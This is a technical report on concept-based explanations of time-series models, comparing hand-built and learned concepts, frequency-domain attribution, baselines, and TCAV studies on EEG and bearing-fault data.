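# Hand-built and learned concepts for explaining time-series models

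## What a concept-based explanation of a time-series model is

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms of concepts, which are patterns that people recognise, such as a rising trend or an irregular heartbeat, rather than individual input values. A person defines hand-built concepts beforehand, using labelled examples, a formula or a rule. An algorithm extracts learned concepts from the data or from the model's internal activity, and people interpret them afterwards.

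A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as a patient's pulse or the pressure in an engine. When several sensors record together, or one sensor records along several axes, each measured variable is a channel. Engineers train neural networks on such data mainly for classification, where the network assigns one label to a series, and forecasting, where it predicts the next values. In *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) express both tasks as estimating P(Y | x≤t), the probability of an output Y given every measurement up to time t. Y is one of K labels in classification and a window of L values in forecasting.

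Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, studied a small classification problem using OPPORTUNITY, a collection of sensor recordings of four people doing daily activities. They kept one channel, an axis of an accelerometer above the right knee, and cut it into windows of 90 points, about three seconds each. A recurrent network, which processes the series step by step, labeled each window stand, walk, sit or lie. Ten such networks averaged about 76% accuracy on test recordings. Jiang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *ConceptTS*, studied a forecasting problem, predicting air quality at three monitoring sites in Beijing from past readings and other channels such as temperature and wind speed.

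### From points to concepts

Suppose the network labels a window "walk" and someone asks why. The usual answer is an attribution, a score for how much some part of the input contributed to the prediction. The simplest attributions score every point separately. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives |∂f/∂x_t| as one formula for the importance of the measurement at time t. This is the rate at which the output f changes when only that measurement changes. A variant multiplies the derivative by the measurement, x_t · ∂f/∂x_t. Both formulas produce 90 scores for the window, one for each measurement.

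These numbers can identify a moment that mattered, such as a sudden jolt. They do badly with a pattern that belongs to the whole window, such as a trend, because its influence is spread over every point. Jutte and colleagues showed this on a second model, which predicts the remaining life of an aircraft engine from pressure readings. Scores over single points were scattered along the series, while scores over concepts ranked the trend clearly first. This is one example chosen by proponents of the concept method, but the dilution is real, since an influence shared among a hundred points leaves very little for each.

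Attributions can also be hard to interpret. De Felice and colleagues point out that a clinician may struggle with "timestep 47" but can work with "onset of tachycardia" (an abnormally fast heartbeat). Jiang and colleagues note that even if an attribution picks out the right channels and hours in the Beijing data, a practitioner still has to work out whether the joint change was a pollution episode, a shift in the weather or the ordinary daily cycle.

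For the knee windows, Jutte and colleagues split each signal into six components, each standing for one concept. Most of the influence came from "Bias", the average level of the signal, and "Scale", the size of its largest swing. The researchers took the average level to reflect the angle of the knee, which differs between standing and sitting, and the largest swing to reflect how much the leg moves, which is greatest in walking. An explanation might be that the model classified a window as "walk" mainly because the signal swings widely. This is short, and a physiotherapist could dispute it. However, the scores alone do not establish the link to knee angles, which rests on the researchers' intuition about how legs move.

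A concept-based explanation is a form of attribution that assigns contributions to concepts rather than to single data points. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes it as ordinary attribution extended to variables that the data do not contain explicitly. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as f(x) ≈ b + φ₁(x) + … + φₖ(x), where b is a baseline value and each φ is the contribution of one concept. The knee explanation has six such terms, whereas an attribution to single points would have 90.

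### What counts as a concept

The literature has no agreed definition of a concept. In their survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) found four uses of the word: attributes that people define, clusters of similar samples that a network has learned, typical training examples or parts of them, and fragments of text describing a class. Jutte and colleagues also say there is no agreed definition, and treat a concept as a unit at a higher level than the individual input features.

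Definitions of a concept differ mostly in whether they require human meaning. De Felice and colleagues define a concept as a random variable with an interpretation meaningful to people, which may be binary, categorical or real-valued. Kůr and colleagues define it as any function that takes an input and returns a value between 0 and 1, where 0 means the concept is absent and 1 means it is present. A cluster that nobody can interpret is therefore a concept under the second definition but not the first. This matters when comparing hand-built and learned concepts, because learned concepts characteristically fail by being uninterpretable, and a definition that requires meaning excludes those failures before anyone has looked for them.

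This report defines a concept loosely, as a pattern above the level of single data points that someone uses to explain a prediction. The definition doesn't assume that people understand the pattern, so that has to be tested. For time series, *Guided by Stars* (2025) lists periodic trends, abrupt changes, short recurring shapes and statistical features such as amplitude, duration and variability. A concept can also build up over time. In an example from De Felice and colleagues, an engineer watching a machine distinguishes overheating, when the current temperature is above a threshold, from thermal stress, which is the accumulated exposure to high temperatures.

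### Four jobs

Every method has to define a concept, detect it in a given signal, score its effect on the prediction, and give it a name that people understand.

For the knee data, Jutte and colleagues define the concept "Scale" as the largest absolute value left in a window after subtracting its trend and average level. Detecting the concept means computing that number. To score it, they replace the window's Scale with that of other windows from the training data, record how the network's output changes, and average the changes over combinations of replaced and unreplaced concepts. The averaging rule, Shapley values, comes from game theory. The researchers started with the name and wrote the formula to fit it, so they don't have to work out what to call the concept afterwards.

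*Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025) takes the opposite approach and extracts concepts from a trained network. Its algorithm collects the network's activations, the numbers computed inside its layers, at every time step of many signals and sorts them into clusters. Each cluster centre defines a concept. To detect that concept in a new signal, the algorithm marks the time steps whose activations lie closest to the centre. It then scores the concept by how sensitive the network's outputs are to the marked steps. The user gets a numbered cluster and a set of highlighted stretches of signal, and somebody must then look at the stretches and decide what they have in common.

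Hand-built and learned concepts differ in who defines them and when they are named. They do not differ in the same way in the other two jobs. Kůr and colleagues show that once an algorithm has extracted concepts from the activations, standard attribution methods can score them as they score ordinary input features.

When people define the concepts, they choose what the explanation can mention. Holzapfel and colleagues object that the concepts people label may not be the ones the model uses. For example, if a network classified the knee windows by some quirk of the sensor, the explanation would still be in terms of level, swing and trend. Concepts defined by an algorithm are at least tied to the data or the model, but a cluster may not match anything a person would recognise, or a person may give it a name that fits the first dozen examples but not the rest.

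Many methods fall between hand-built and learned concepts. In *ConceptTS*, a large language model receives summary statistics of the data and proposes concepts such as "wind speed rising", each with a short program that checks whether a segment (a run of consecutive time steps) shows it. The concepts are named before they are found in the data, as hand-built ones are, but no person writes the rules or labels the segments. *TimeSAE* (2026) instead learns its concepts during training and then matches them to samples known to contain a target concept. The survey by Poeta and colleagues has separate categories for such methods, "hybrid" for those that combine a few annotated concepts with extracted ones and "generated" for those that get their concepts from an external model. Even concepts that are clearly learned depend on human choices. Holzapfel and colleagues choose in advance which network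 layers the algorithm uses, and an image method that Kůr and colleagues analyse requires the user to set the number of concepts.

### Explaining a finished model, or building one around concepts

A post-hoc explanation describes an already trained model without changing it. The alternative is to build the model around concepts from the start. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck, a layer of concept values from which the model must compute its prediction.

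The choice between a post-hoc method and a concept bottleneck is separate from the one between hand-built and learned concepts, and all four combinations exist. Poeta and colleagues recommend post-hoc methods where a model already exists or where no loss of accuracy is acceptable. The serious drawback they name is that a post-hoc method cannot guarantee that the model uses the concepts, since nothing in training required it to. A bottleneck does require this, but often makes the model less accurate. Even with a bottleneck, the concept values can carry extra information about the label that their names do not suggest, a problem known as information leakage.

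Jutte and colleagues tried both arrangements on the knee data. Networks trained on the raw signal averaged 75.8% accuracy, and networks that received the six components as separate input channels averaged 76.9%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The second group of networks had lost no information, because the six components can be recombined into the original signal by addition (and multiplication for one or two of them). A true bottleneck passes on only the concept values and discards the rest, so these results don't show that it would keep the same accuracy.

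### What makes one explanation better than another

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model uses to make its predictions. A common check is to remove the concepts ranked as important and see whether the prediction changes. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, tests image explanations by deleting and inserting concepts.

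Coverage, which most papers call completeness, is how much of the model's behaviour the whole set of concepts can account for. Kůr and colleagues define the coverage error as the smallest error with which any function of the concept values alone could reproduce the model's outputs. For learned concepts from which a decoder can rebuild the activations, they prove that the coverage error is at most L times the rebuilding error, where L limits how steeply the output can change as the activations change. This guarantee is weak if L is large. High coverage can also be trivial. The 90 raw points and the six components each cover the knee network perfectly because they contain the whole signal. Coverage also does not imply faithfulness, since the function that reproduces the outputs from the concepts may work quite differently from the model.

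Understandability is whether people grasp what a concept means, so only people can judge it. Poeta and colleagues describe a test in which participants try to find the one intruder among several examples of a concept. Grobrügge and colleagues see a conflict between understandability and faithfulness, since methods for discovering concepts in images have often favored one at the expense of the other.

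An explanation is stable if it changes little when someone repeats the training or the extraction. Jutte and colleagues make a modest check of stability by reporting the spread of each concept's score across their ten networks.

Explaining a model with concepts can require labelling, an expert's time and computation, and some accuracy may be lost. Sometimes, though, concepts reduce the computation needed. An exact Shapley calculation considers every combination of features, which means 64 combinations for six concepts and more than 10²⁷ for 90 time points. Jutte and colleagues used so few concepts that they could compute their scores exactly, whereas methods that score single points have to sample the combinations.

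### Origins in image research

The main ideas came from work on photographs. Heat maps over pixels could show which region of an image mattered to a classifier, but not what about that region mattered. In 2018 Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors. A user collects images that show a concept, such as a beak, and images that do not. The method then finds how the network's activations differ between the two sets and measures how strongly that difference affects a class score. In 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues removed the need for collected examples with an algorithm that cuts images into segments, clusters the segments by their activations and treats each cluster as a concept. In 2020 Koh and colleagues published the concept bottleneck model, which predicts human-annotated attributes and computes the label from them. Time series came later and received less attention.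 Of the sixteen post-hoc methods that Poeta and colleagues tabulate from the literature up to July 2023, fourteen handle images or video, and only one handles time series.

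## Why signals offer less to build concepts from than images

In the last step of Ghorbani and colleagues' image algorithm, a person looks at a group of image pieces and recognizes wheels or beaks. Applied to the knee recordings, the same procedure would produce groups of short wavy lines. A wavy line could come from walking, fidgeting in a chair or a loose sensor strap.

### Pieces that are hard to name

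In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) trace the problem to the units of the data. Pixels and words often correspond to things people recognise, while neighbouring time points need not form anything coherent. In *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, Schlegel and Keim (2021) reviewed attempts to show attributions on signals as heat maps. A heat map on a photograph colours a picture the viewer already understands, but even experts find heat maps on line plots hard to interpret. High attribution scores can also sit right beside scores near zero, which is odd if the model has learned a pattern that lasts for some time.

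*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison in which people preferred similar training examples to heat maps as explanations for time series. This limited evidence fits the complaint that a marked stretch of signal means little by itself, though people can prefer an explanation without understanding it.

### Patterns that sit in no single point

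Some patterns have no single location to mark. Suppose the knee sensor swings twice a second (2 Hz) while its wearer walks. A three-second window at 30 readings a second holds 90 points, and an idealised version of the signal is x_n = cos(2π · 2n/30) for n = 0 to 89. Each swing takes 15 points, so the window holds six swings. The rhythm is spread across the whole window, and setting any one reading to zero reduces the amplitude of the 2 Hz wave by at most 1/45, or about 2%.

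The Fourier transform rewrites the same window as a sum of waves that complete 0, 1, 2 or more whole cycles within it. Each wave has its own frequency bin, and in a three-second window the bins are 1/3 Hz apart. The 2 Hz gait completes six cycles, so all of it falls into bin 6, and an explanation needs one score instead of 90. A mirror-image bin holds the same information as bin 6.

Real walking may not complete a whole number of cycles in the window. A gait of 2.1 Hz completes 6.3 cycles in three seconds, so its energy spreads into the neighbouring frequency bins. Most natural signals also occupy a range of frequencies, which is why *FLEXtime* (2024), a method for scoring frequencies, works with bands.

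Kechris and colleagues tested the idea on a network whose filters they had set by hand, so they knew how it worked. It separated waves of around 1 Hz from waves of around 4 Hz, using one filter that passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another that passes those above. Attribution over time points highlighted moments at regular intervals but didn't show why they mattered. Attribution over frequencies picked out the 1 Hz component for one class and the 4 Hz component for the other. They also proved that, for a pure wave passing through one such filter, the frequency's score exactly equals the network's output, ab/π, where a is the wave's amplitude and b is the filter's gain at that frequency.

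A trend has the same problem. Jutte and colleagues point out that no subsequence contains it either, so cutting the signal into longer pieces does not help.

### No obvious value for "absent"

To score a feature, most attribution methods compare the input with one from which the feature is missing. Integrated gradients, a widely used method, makes the comparison explicit:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × the average of ∂F/∂x_i along the straight line from x′ to x

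The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), where F is the model's output, x is the input and x′ is the baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. A reading that equals its baseline value scores zero, however much the model depends on it.

For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, argue that signals have no equivalent. In a raw record of household electricity use, zero means the appliance is off. But engineers often shift each series to an average of zero before training, so zero then means average consumption and "off" becomes a negative number. Attribution methods with a zero baseline then assign scores to stretches in which nothing happened.

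Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) observe in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* that an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is never zero throughout. Cardiologists compare a recording with the heart at rest, so Getnet and colleagues use a resting ECG as the baseline. If the resting segment starts at a different phase of the heartbeat from the recording being explained, the difference x − x′ between the two mostly measures the misalignment. They therefore slide the resting segment through one heartbeat cycle and keep the position that best matches the recording.

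Even a sensible baseline determines what the explanation can find. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) tested three baselines on signals from several pressure sensors: constant zero, each channel's fluctuations without its average level, and the levels without the fluctuations. By the formula above, the second baseline gives credit only to levels and the third only to fluctuations. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a variable may appear important simply because it is the farthest from the chosen baseline.

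The contrast with images is weaker than it sounds, though. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the zero baseline "often pathological", because the resulting pixel scores conflate importance to the model with not being black. In a picture of a black cat on a pale sofa, the cat's blackest pixels would score zero. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025), a paper on brain imaging, describes the general ambiguity that any baseline drawn from the range of possible inputs may also be an ordinary input. Image researchers have a conventional baseline, and its failures are less visible. Jutte and colleagues avoid choosing a single value by substituting concepts from other training windows.

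### Explaining the model in another form of its input

If a pattern is clearer in frequencies than in time points, one can explain the model in frequencies even though it was trained on time points. Vielhaben and colleagues introduced a "virtual inspection layer" for this in 2023. They convert the signal x into its frequency form, T(x), and place the reverse conversion, T⁻¹, in front of the trained network. Since T⁻¹(T(x)) = x, the network receives the same numbers as before and doesn't need retraining.

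They then score the time points with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and passes it back through the network, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution. The extra layer lets them take one more step. Each reading x_n is a sum of contributions c_kn, one from each frequency k, so frequency k receives

R_k = Σ_n (c_kn / x_n) · R_n

where R_n is the score of reading n. The contributions to each reading add up to x_n, so the total score is the same in both forms.

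The researchers tested this on artificial signals of 2,560 points, each containing some combination of four known frequencies that the network had to identify. With the full Fourier transform, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the right frequencies. But a Fourier transform of the whole signal doesn't show when a frequency occurred. The usual remedy is to cut the signal into short windows and transform each one, which shows roughly when each frequency occurs but blurs the frequencies. The share of positive relevance on the right frequencies fell to 80% with windows half the length of the signal, 67% with quarter-length windows and 36% with tenth-length windows.

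Every choice of window length trades time resolution against frequency resolution. Cutting the three-second knee window into one-second pieces would show when the walking began, but the frequency bins would then be 1 Hz apart, too far to separate a gait of 2 Hz from one of 2.4 Hz. Because the artificial signals never changed over time, the test shows only the drawback of short windows and not their benefit.

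The method was most useful for finding shortcuts. Vielhaben and colleagues added noise to every "zero" in a set of spoken-digit recordings, and the trained network then labeled 98% of noisy recordings as zero. The only visible clue in the time domain was some relevance in the silence before and after the word. In the frequency domain, the relevance was between 0 and 50 Hz, where the noise was. A second network sorted single heartbeats into five types with 95.3% accuracy. For one normal beat, the time-domain scores highlighted the QRS complex, the sharp spike that a cardiologist would also examine. But the highest-scoring frequency for 44.3% of the test beats was zero, which is just the average level of the signal. The researchers had planted the first shortcut and could confirm it, but their evidence that the heartbeat network also used one comes from the relevance scores.

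Rezaei and Liu generalised the procedure in 2024. They take any reversible transformation F, compute z = F(x), and define a wrapped model M′(z) = M(F⁻¹(z)), which gives the same predictions as the original M. Any attribution method can then score the entries of z. They present this as an advance on virtual inspection layers, which they describe as tied to relevance propagation. That is not quite fair, since Vielhaben and colleagues had already run integrated gradients through theirs. The newer part is the choice of transformations. Besides frequency and time-frequency, Rezaei and Liu proposed three:

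- "Min zero" shifts a series so that its lowest value is zero, and stores the shift as an extra entry so that it can be undone.
- "Difference" replaces each reading by its change from the previous one, so that zero means nothing happened.
- "Decomposition" splits a series into components, such as a trend and cycles, that add up to the original.

Rezaei and Liu compared the forms on eight datasets with nine attribution methods and two kinds of network. Sparsity, from 0 to 1, measured how strongly the attribution scores were concentrated on a few entries. Faithfulness was the share of series whose predicted label changed when they set the entries with non-negligible scores to zero. The table gives their results for integrated gradients on a ResNet, one of the two networks. They did not report sparsity when faithfulness was below 50%.

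| Data | Time domain: faithfulness (sparsity) | Alternative form | Alternative: faithfulness (sparsity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine noise (FordA) | 51% (0.58) | Frequency | 98% (0.90) |
| Heartbeats (ECG5000) | 5% (not given) | Difference | 100% (0.80) |
| Hand movements (GunPoint) | 50% (0.48) | Frequency | 64% (0.88) |
| Spoken digits (AudioMNIST) | 88% (0.87) | Time-frequency | 75% (0.93) |
| Household devices (ElectricDevices) | 100% (0.67) | Min zero | 75% (0.77) |
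| Earthquakes | 82% (0.85) | Min zero | 77% (0.90) |

The engine noise result is the convincing one. In the last three rows, the explanations became sparser but less faithful, perhaps partly because a sparser explanation deletes less of the signal. The heartbeat result is biased the other way, because setting one difference to zero shifts every later reading and so flips labels easily. On the other network, integrated gradients already reached 89% on the same heartbeats in the time domain. Rezaei and Liu also assume that sparser explanations are easier to understand, but they did not test this on people.

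Later methods masked frequencies directly. *FreqRISE* (2024) repeatedly hides random parts of a signal's frequency content and scores each part by the average class probability when that part is visible. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) notes that this takes many samples and often gives noisy maps. *FLEXtime* avoids both problems by learning a mask over frequency bands, but it assumes that the frequency content stays the same throughout the signal.

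Kechris and colleagues extended integrated gradients to any reversible, differentiable transformation and applied the method to a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the top 3% of frequency features changed the estimate by an average of 66 beats per minute, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points. Much of that gap probably comes from the signal itself, because a pulse is concentrated in a few frequencies but spread across many time points.

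### Several channels at one instant

Changing the form of a single channel does not make patterns that span several channels easier to see. People see a pixel's red, green and blue values as one colour, but they don't see simultaneous readings of temperature, wind speed and pollution in the Beijing air-quality data as one thing, because each measures something different. A concept such as "stagnant air" might require low wind in one channel, followed hours later by rising pollution in another. Vielhaben and colleagues can apply their method to each channel separately, but they acknowledge that it then misses interactions between channels, which could matter for ECGs.

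A single channel can also mix several signals. A scalp electrode, for example, picks up epileptic activity, muscle movement and electrical noise together. Kechris and colleagues used independent component analysis to separate the 19 channels of a brain recording into statistically independent sources, then scored each source's importance to a seizure detector. Keeping only the top-scoring source changed the predicted seizure probability by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for a source chosen at random. The useful unit here was a source spread across channels, rather than a stretch of time or a single channel.

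### Boundaries and concepts depend on each other

Before grouping pieces of a signal, someone has to decide where each piece begins and ends. Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody can define a pattern without its limits or place the limits without knowing which pattern to look for. An irregular heart rhythm, for example, lies in the spacing of the beats, so a window cut around a single beat cannot contain it, and only someone who already had rhythm in mind would cut a longer one. The problem is smaller for photographs because objects tend to have visible edges, which an algorithm can follow before anyone knows what the object is.

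Concepts for signals are commonly built from fixed-length windows or from patterns that experts specify in advance. *ShapeX* (2025) instead learns shapelets, short characteristic shapes, then finds where each one matches a new series and scores the matching segments. This should work well for signals in which the informative shape recurs in much the same form, but it is of little use for trends.

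*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compared eight segmentation algorithms and found that the number of segments affected explanation quality more than the choice of algorithm did. Segments of equal length outperformed most of the purpose-built methods, so placing boundaries carefully seems to improve attribution little. Boundaries matter more for concepts, because a segment can receive a score without meaning anything, but a person can name a group of segments only if the segments have something in common.

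Even when a signal is divided at the right points, the meaning of a segment depends on its context. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a flat segment, which is expected after a quiet interval but surprising after a spike. In a factory, a flat segment after a quiet interval might be an idle machine, while one after a spike might be a machine that has just broken. Grouping segments by shape puts the two together. Abeywickrama and colleagues instead group segments by how far they depart from a forecast.

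### Where the difficulty is real

Some signals are easy to read. Cardiologists diagnose from a missing P wave or an inverted T wave, which are named parts of the heartbeat with recognisable shapes. Getnet and colleagues trained a network to recognise physical exertion from ECGs and found the highest scores on the P and T waves, so a cardiologist could discuss the result in ordinary clinical terms. These parts had names long before anyone needed to explain a neural network, but a model may not use them, as the network that relied on average levels shows.

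Recordings of known gestures are similar. The GunPoint data track a hand that either draws a gun or only points, and a person could describe the curve as raising, holding and lowering the hand. Rezaei and Liu expected the difference form to suit these data best, but frequencies gave the sparsest explanations, because such a slow movement contains only a few low frequencies. "The first few frequency components" is shorter than "the hand paused on the way up", but most readers would find it a worse explanation.

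Image patches can be ambiguous too. A patch of stripes might stand for a zebra, for stripes in general or for strong contrast, and a patch of plain blue is as hard to interpret without its surroundings as a flat stretch of signal. The difference in clarity is one of degree, and nobody in this debate seems to have measured it by asking people to name both image patches and stretches of signal.

The difficulty of building concepts is serious for engine noise, vibration, brain recordings and most body-worn motion sensors, where the answer depends on a rate, a mixture of sources or a slow drift. It is also serious for industrial and weather data in which the pattern is a relation between channels. It is mild for heartbeats and familiar gestures. In records with a natural zero, such as electricity use, the baseline is missing largely because of normalisation, which engineers can undo.

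Speech falls in between. Hardly anyone can read a raw waveform, but when Vielhaben and colleagues explained a network that classified speakers by sex, much of the relevance for female voices lay between 182 and 255 Hz. This is within the known pitch range of women's voices, so "high-pitched voice" is a fair name for the concept. But someone had to know beforehand to look at frequency. Kechris and colleagues warn that a badly chosen representation of the signal still produces clean-looking relevance maps, which may be meaningless.

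## Concepts defined by labelled examples

Someone who suspects that a heart model relies on irregular beats can collect recordings that contain them instead of writing a formula for irregularity. The recordings are then used to find how the trained network represents irregular beats. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) works this way. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues developed it for images in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which they presented at a conference in 2018. Researchers adapted concept testing to signals between 2020 and 2024. A 2026 study of heart models then tested whether TCAV gives the same result when the network is retrained.

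### From examples to a score

TCAV needs a trained network, one of its layers, and two sets of inputs, one showing the concept and the other random. The user runs both sets through the network and records the chosen layer's activations a = f(x) for each input x, a list of m numbers for a layer with m units. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups, which gives weights w and an offset b such that w·a + b is positive for most concept activations and negative for most random ones. The vector w is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the groups. Scaled to length one, it becomes the concept activation vector v, which points towards "more of the concept".

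The next step measures whether moving in that direction matters to the prediction. Let h_k be the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into a score for class k. The sensitivity of an input x is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

This is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move a little way along v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which this rate is positive:

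TCAV = (number of inputs x in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in class k)

In an invented example, the knee-sensor network has a layer with only two units, and the concept is "regular swinging". Two windows with the concept produce activations (4, 7) and (7, 3), and two random windows produce (0, 4) and (3, 0). The best separating line runs midway between the pairs, and the direction perpendicular to it is v = (0.8, 0.6). The table shows this vector applied to four windows labelled "walk".

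| Window | Gradient of the "walk" score | Sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52 |
| B | (0.3, 0) | 0.24 |
| C | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.08 |
| D | (0.1, −0.3) | −0.10 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score uses only the sign, so windows A and C count equally, although A's sensitivity is more than six times C's. If everything after the chosen layer is linear, the gradient is the same for every input, and the score from a single vector can only be 0 or 1. An average of 0.75 over many vectors would then reflect differences between the vectors rather than between the inputs.

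Any two sets of inputs produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected from a direction unrelated to the class, and discard concepts that fail. This guards against results that depend on one random set, but not against results that depend on one trained network, because every run uses the same network.

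A vector can also pass the test without representing the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the three most similar were pinstripes, so the vector probably reflected suits and ties. This kind of mismatch is easy to see in photographs but much harder to see in a signal.

### Brain recordings and expert labels

Kim and colleagues could collect 30 pictures of a concept with an image search engine. There is no similar tool for electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, and a specialist has to mark each event. Two studies reduced the work by reusing labels from an archive at Temple University Hospital, but this limited their concepts to events the archive's specialists had marked.

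In the earlier paper, *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* (2023), Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues took a network pretrained on unlabelled EEGs and trained it further for two tasks. One version detected seizures in 60-second windows with a balanced accuracy of 73%. The other distinguished left-fist from right-fist movements, real or imagined, in four-second windows with 83%. For the seizure task, the concepts were windows containing two types of periodic epileptic discharge, spikes, ordinary background activity or technical artifacts. Each concept had at most 40 examples, which the researchers compared with 50 random sets.

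Both types of periodic discharge had significantly positive scores at nearly all five layers tested, while spikes had significant scores only at the first. Neurologists already associate these discharges with seizures, so the result is reassuring, but a method that gave high scores to anything resembling a seizure would have produced it too. The controls make the result more convincing, since background activity had a significantly negative score at the first layer and the scores for artifacts were not significant.

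For the fist task, the researchers built concepts from anatomy, without labelled events. They split four-second windows of resting EEG into five frequency bands and estimated which parts of the cortex had produced each signal. Within a band, they assigned each window to the area with the largest value of

|power in the window − average power in the session| / standard deviation in the session

For instance, the windows assigned to the right motor cortex became the examples of that concept. Preparing the data also took effort. About 90% of the archive's recordings failed the initial quality criteria, and after some manual checking the researchers had 200 recordings, totalling about 70 hours.

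In the alpha band (8 to 12 Hz), activity in the right somatosensory and motor cortex had a positive score for left-fist movement at all five layers. The score for the same area on the left was negative or not significant, and the score for the primary visual cortex was not significant on either side. This fits the anatomy, since the right side of the brain controls the left hand. However, Madsen and colleagues chose the formula above from several candidates by checking which one showed left-right differences in the fist recordings, the same data they later explained. This favours a concept that works on these data, although it doesn't make the network use the difference.

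In *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data* (2024), Brenner, Knispel and colleagues criticised the 60-second windows because epileptic events are often brief and one window may contain several kinds, so they cut each example to the marked event. Their network separated normal from abnormal EEGs with 85.1% accuracy. They tested its last four layers, drawing 75 examples per concept and repeating the draw 100 times. Spikes and both types of periodic discharge were significant at all four layers. Eye movements, artifacts and background mostly were not, though they had a few high scores in the later layers.

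Brenner and colleagues also asked an epileptologist to annotate recordings from 45 patients at their own hospital in Aachen. Spikes again scored high at every layer. This is better evidence than a second test on the same archive, because the equipment, patients and annotator were all different.

Brenner and colleagues also tested age and sex as concepts, which required no extra labelling because the recordings' file headers contain both. Sex had no significant influence, but the concept for elderly patients had significant scores in the earlier layers. They suggest that this may reflect a slight excess of elderly patients in the training data. But the linear classifier could barely separate elderly patients' recordings from younger patients', so the concept vector may be mostly noise.

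Brenner and colleagues acknowledge that TCAV can miss a crucial factor that nobody thought to test. Every hand-built list of concepts has this limitation, and the shortcuts missed as a result are a major reason for extracting concepts by clustering.

### Examples made by simulation or filtering

When the physics of a concept is well understood, engineers can generate examples instead of collecting them. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, did this for bearings, the rings of rolling balls that support a rotating shaft. If one of the rings is damaged, each ball that passes the damage strikes it and makes the machine vibrate briefly. The number of strikes per second depends on which ring is damaged:

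outer ring: (n/2) · f · (1 − (d/D) · cos α)

inner ring: (n/2) · f · (1 + (d/D) · cos α)

Here n is the number of balls, f is the number of shaft rotations per second, d is the ball diameter, D is the bearing diameter and α is the contact angle. With nine balls, 30 rotations per second, d/D = 0.2 and α = 0, a damaged outer ring produces 108 strikes per second and a damaged inner ring produces 162.

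To simulate an example, Decker and colleagues generate impulses at a chosen strike rate, follow each with a fading vibration, and add noise. They vary the loudness, pitch, fading time and noise in all the examples. They fix the strike rate at the fault's value in the positive examples and vary it in the negative ones. The two sets therefore differ only in the strike rate, so the classifier cannot separate them by loudness. Recorded examples rarely allow such control. However, the simulated signals are cleaner than a real machine's, and the network may respond to them differently.

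The researchers trained five kinds of network to distinguish healthy bearings from inner-ring and outer-ring faults. For each fault and rotation speed, they simulated 200 positive and 200 negative examples, and repeated this ten times. A linear classifier could reliably separate the positive examples from the negative ones at the layer before the output in only two kinds of network, DenseNet and ResNet. The other three also detected faults well, and on one of the two data collections DenseNet and ResNet tended to be less accurate than the rest. TCAV cannot determine whether the other three use different cues or represent the strike rate in a way that a linear classifier cannot detect.

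The clearest result came from bearings with realistic wear. DenseNet's TCAV score was about 80% for outer-ring faults and much lower for inner-ring faults. It also recognised 89% of outer-ring faults (1,013 of 1,136) but only 60% of inner-ring faults (772 of 1,289). This suggests that the network had learned the right physics for one fault and not the other, though the evidence comes from one network and one pair of classes. Because the layer was so close to the output, the 80% may also partly reflect disagreement among the ten repeats rather than among the signals. On artificially damaged bearings from the same collection, most scores were around 50% or well below, so the networks apparently relied on other patterns, even though they represented the strike rate.

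Filtering is another way to make examples. Küsters, Schichtel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Conceptual Explanations of Neural Network Prediction for Time Series* that heat maps are poor at showing global causes of a prediction, which matter more in time series than in images or language. Holzapfel and colleagues describe the paper's method as relating concepts to specific frequencies and using handcrafted filters to create the negative examples. For the knee data, a positive example could be a walking window, and its negative could be the same window with the frequencies around 2 Hz removed. The two would share the same person, posture and sensor noise, so the comparison would be more closely controlled than one with random recordings. But a person still has to choose the frequencies, and a filtered signal may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

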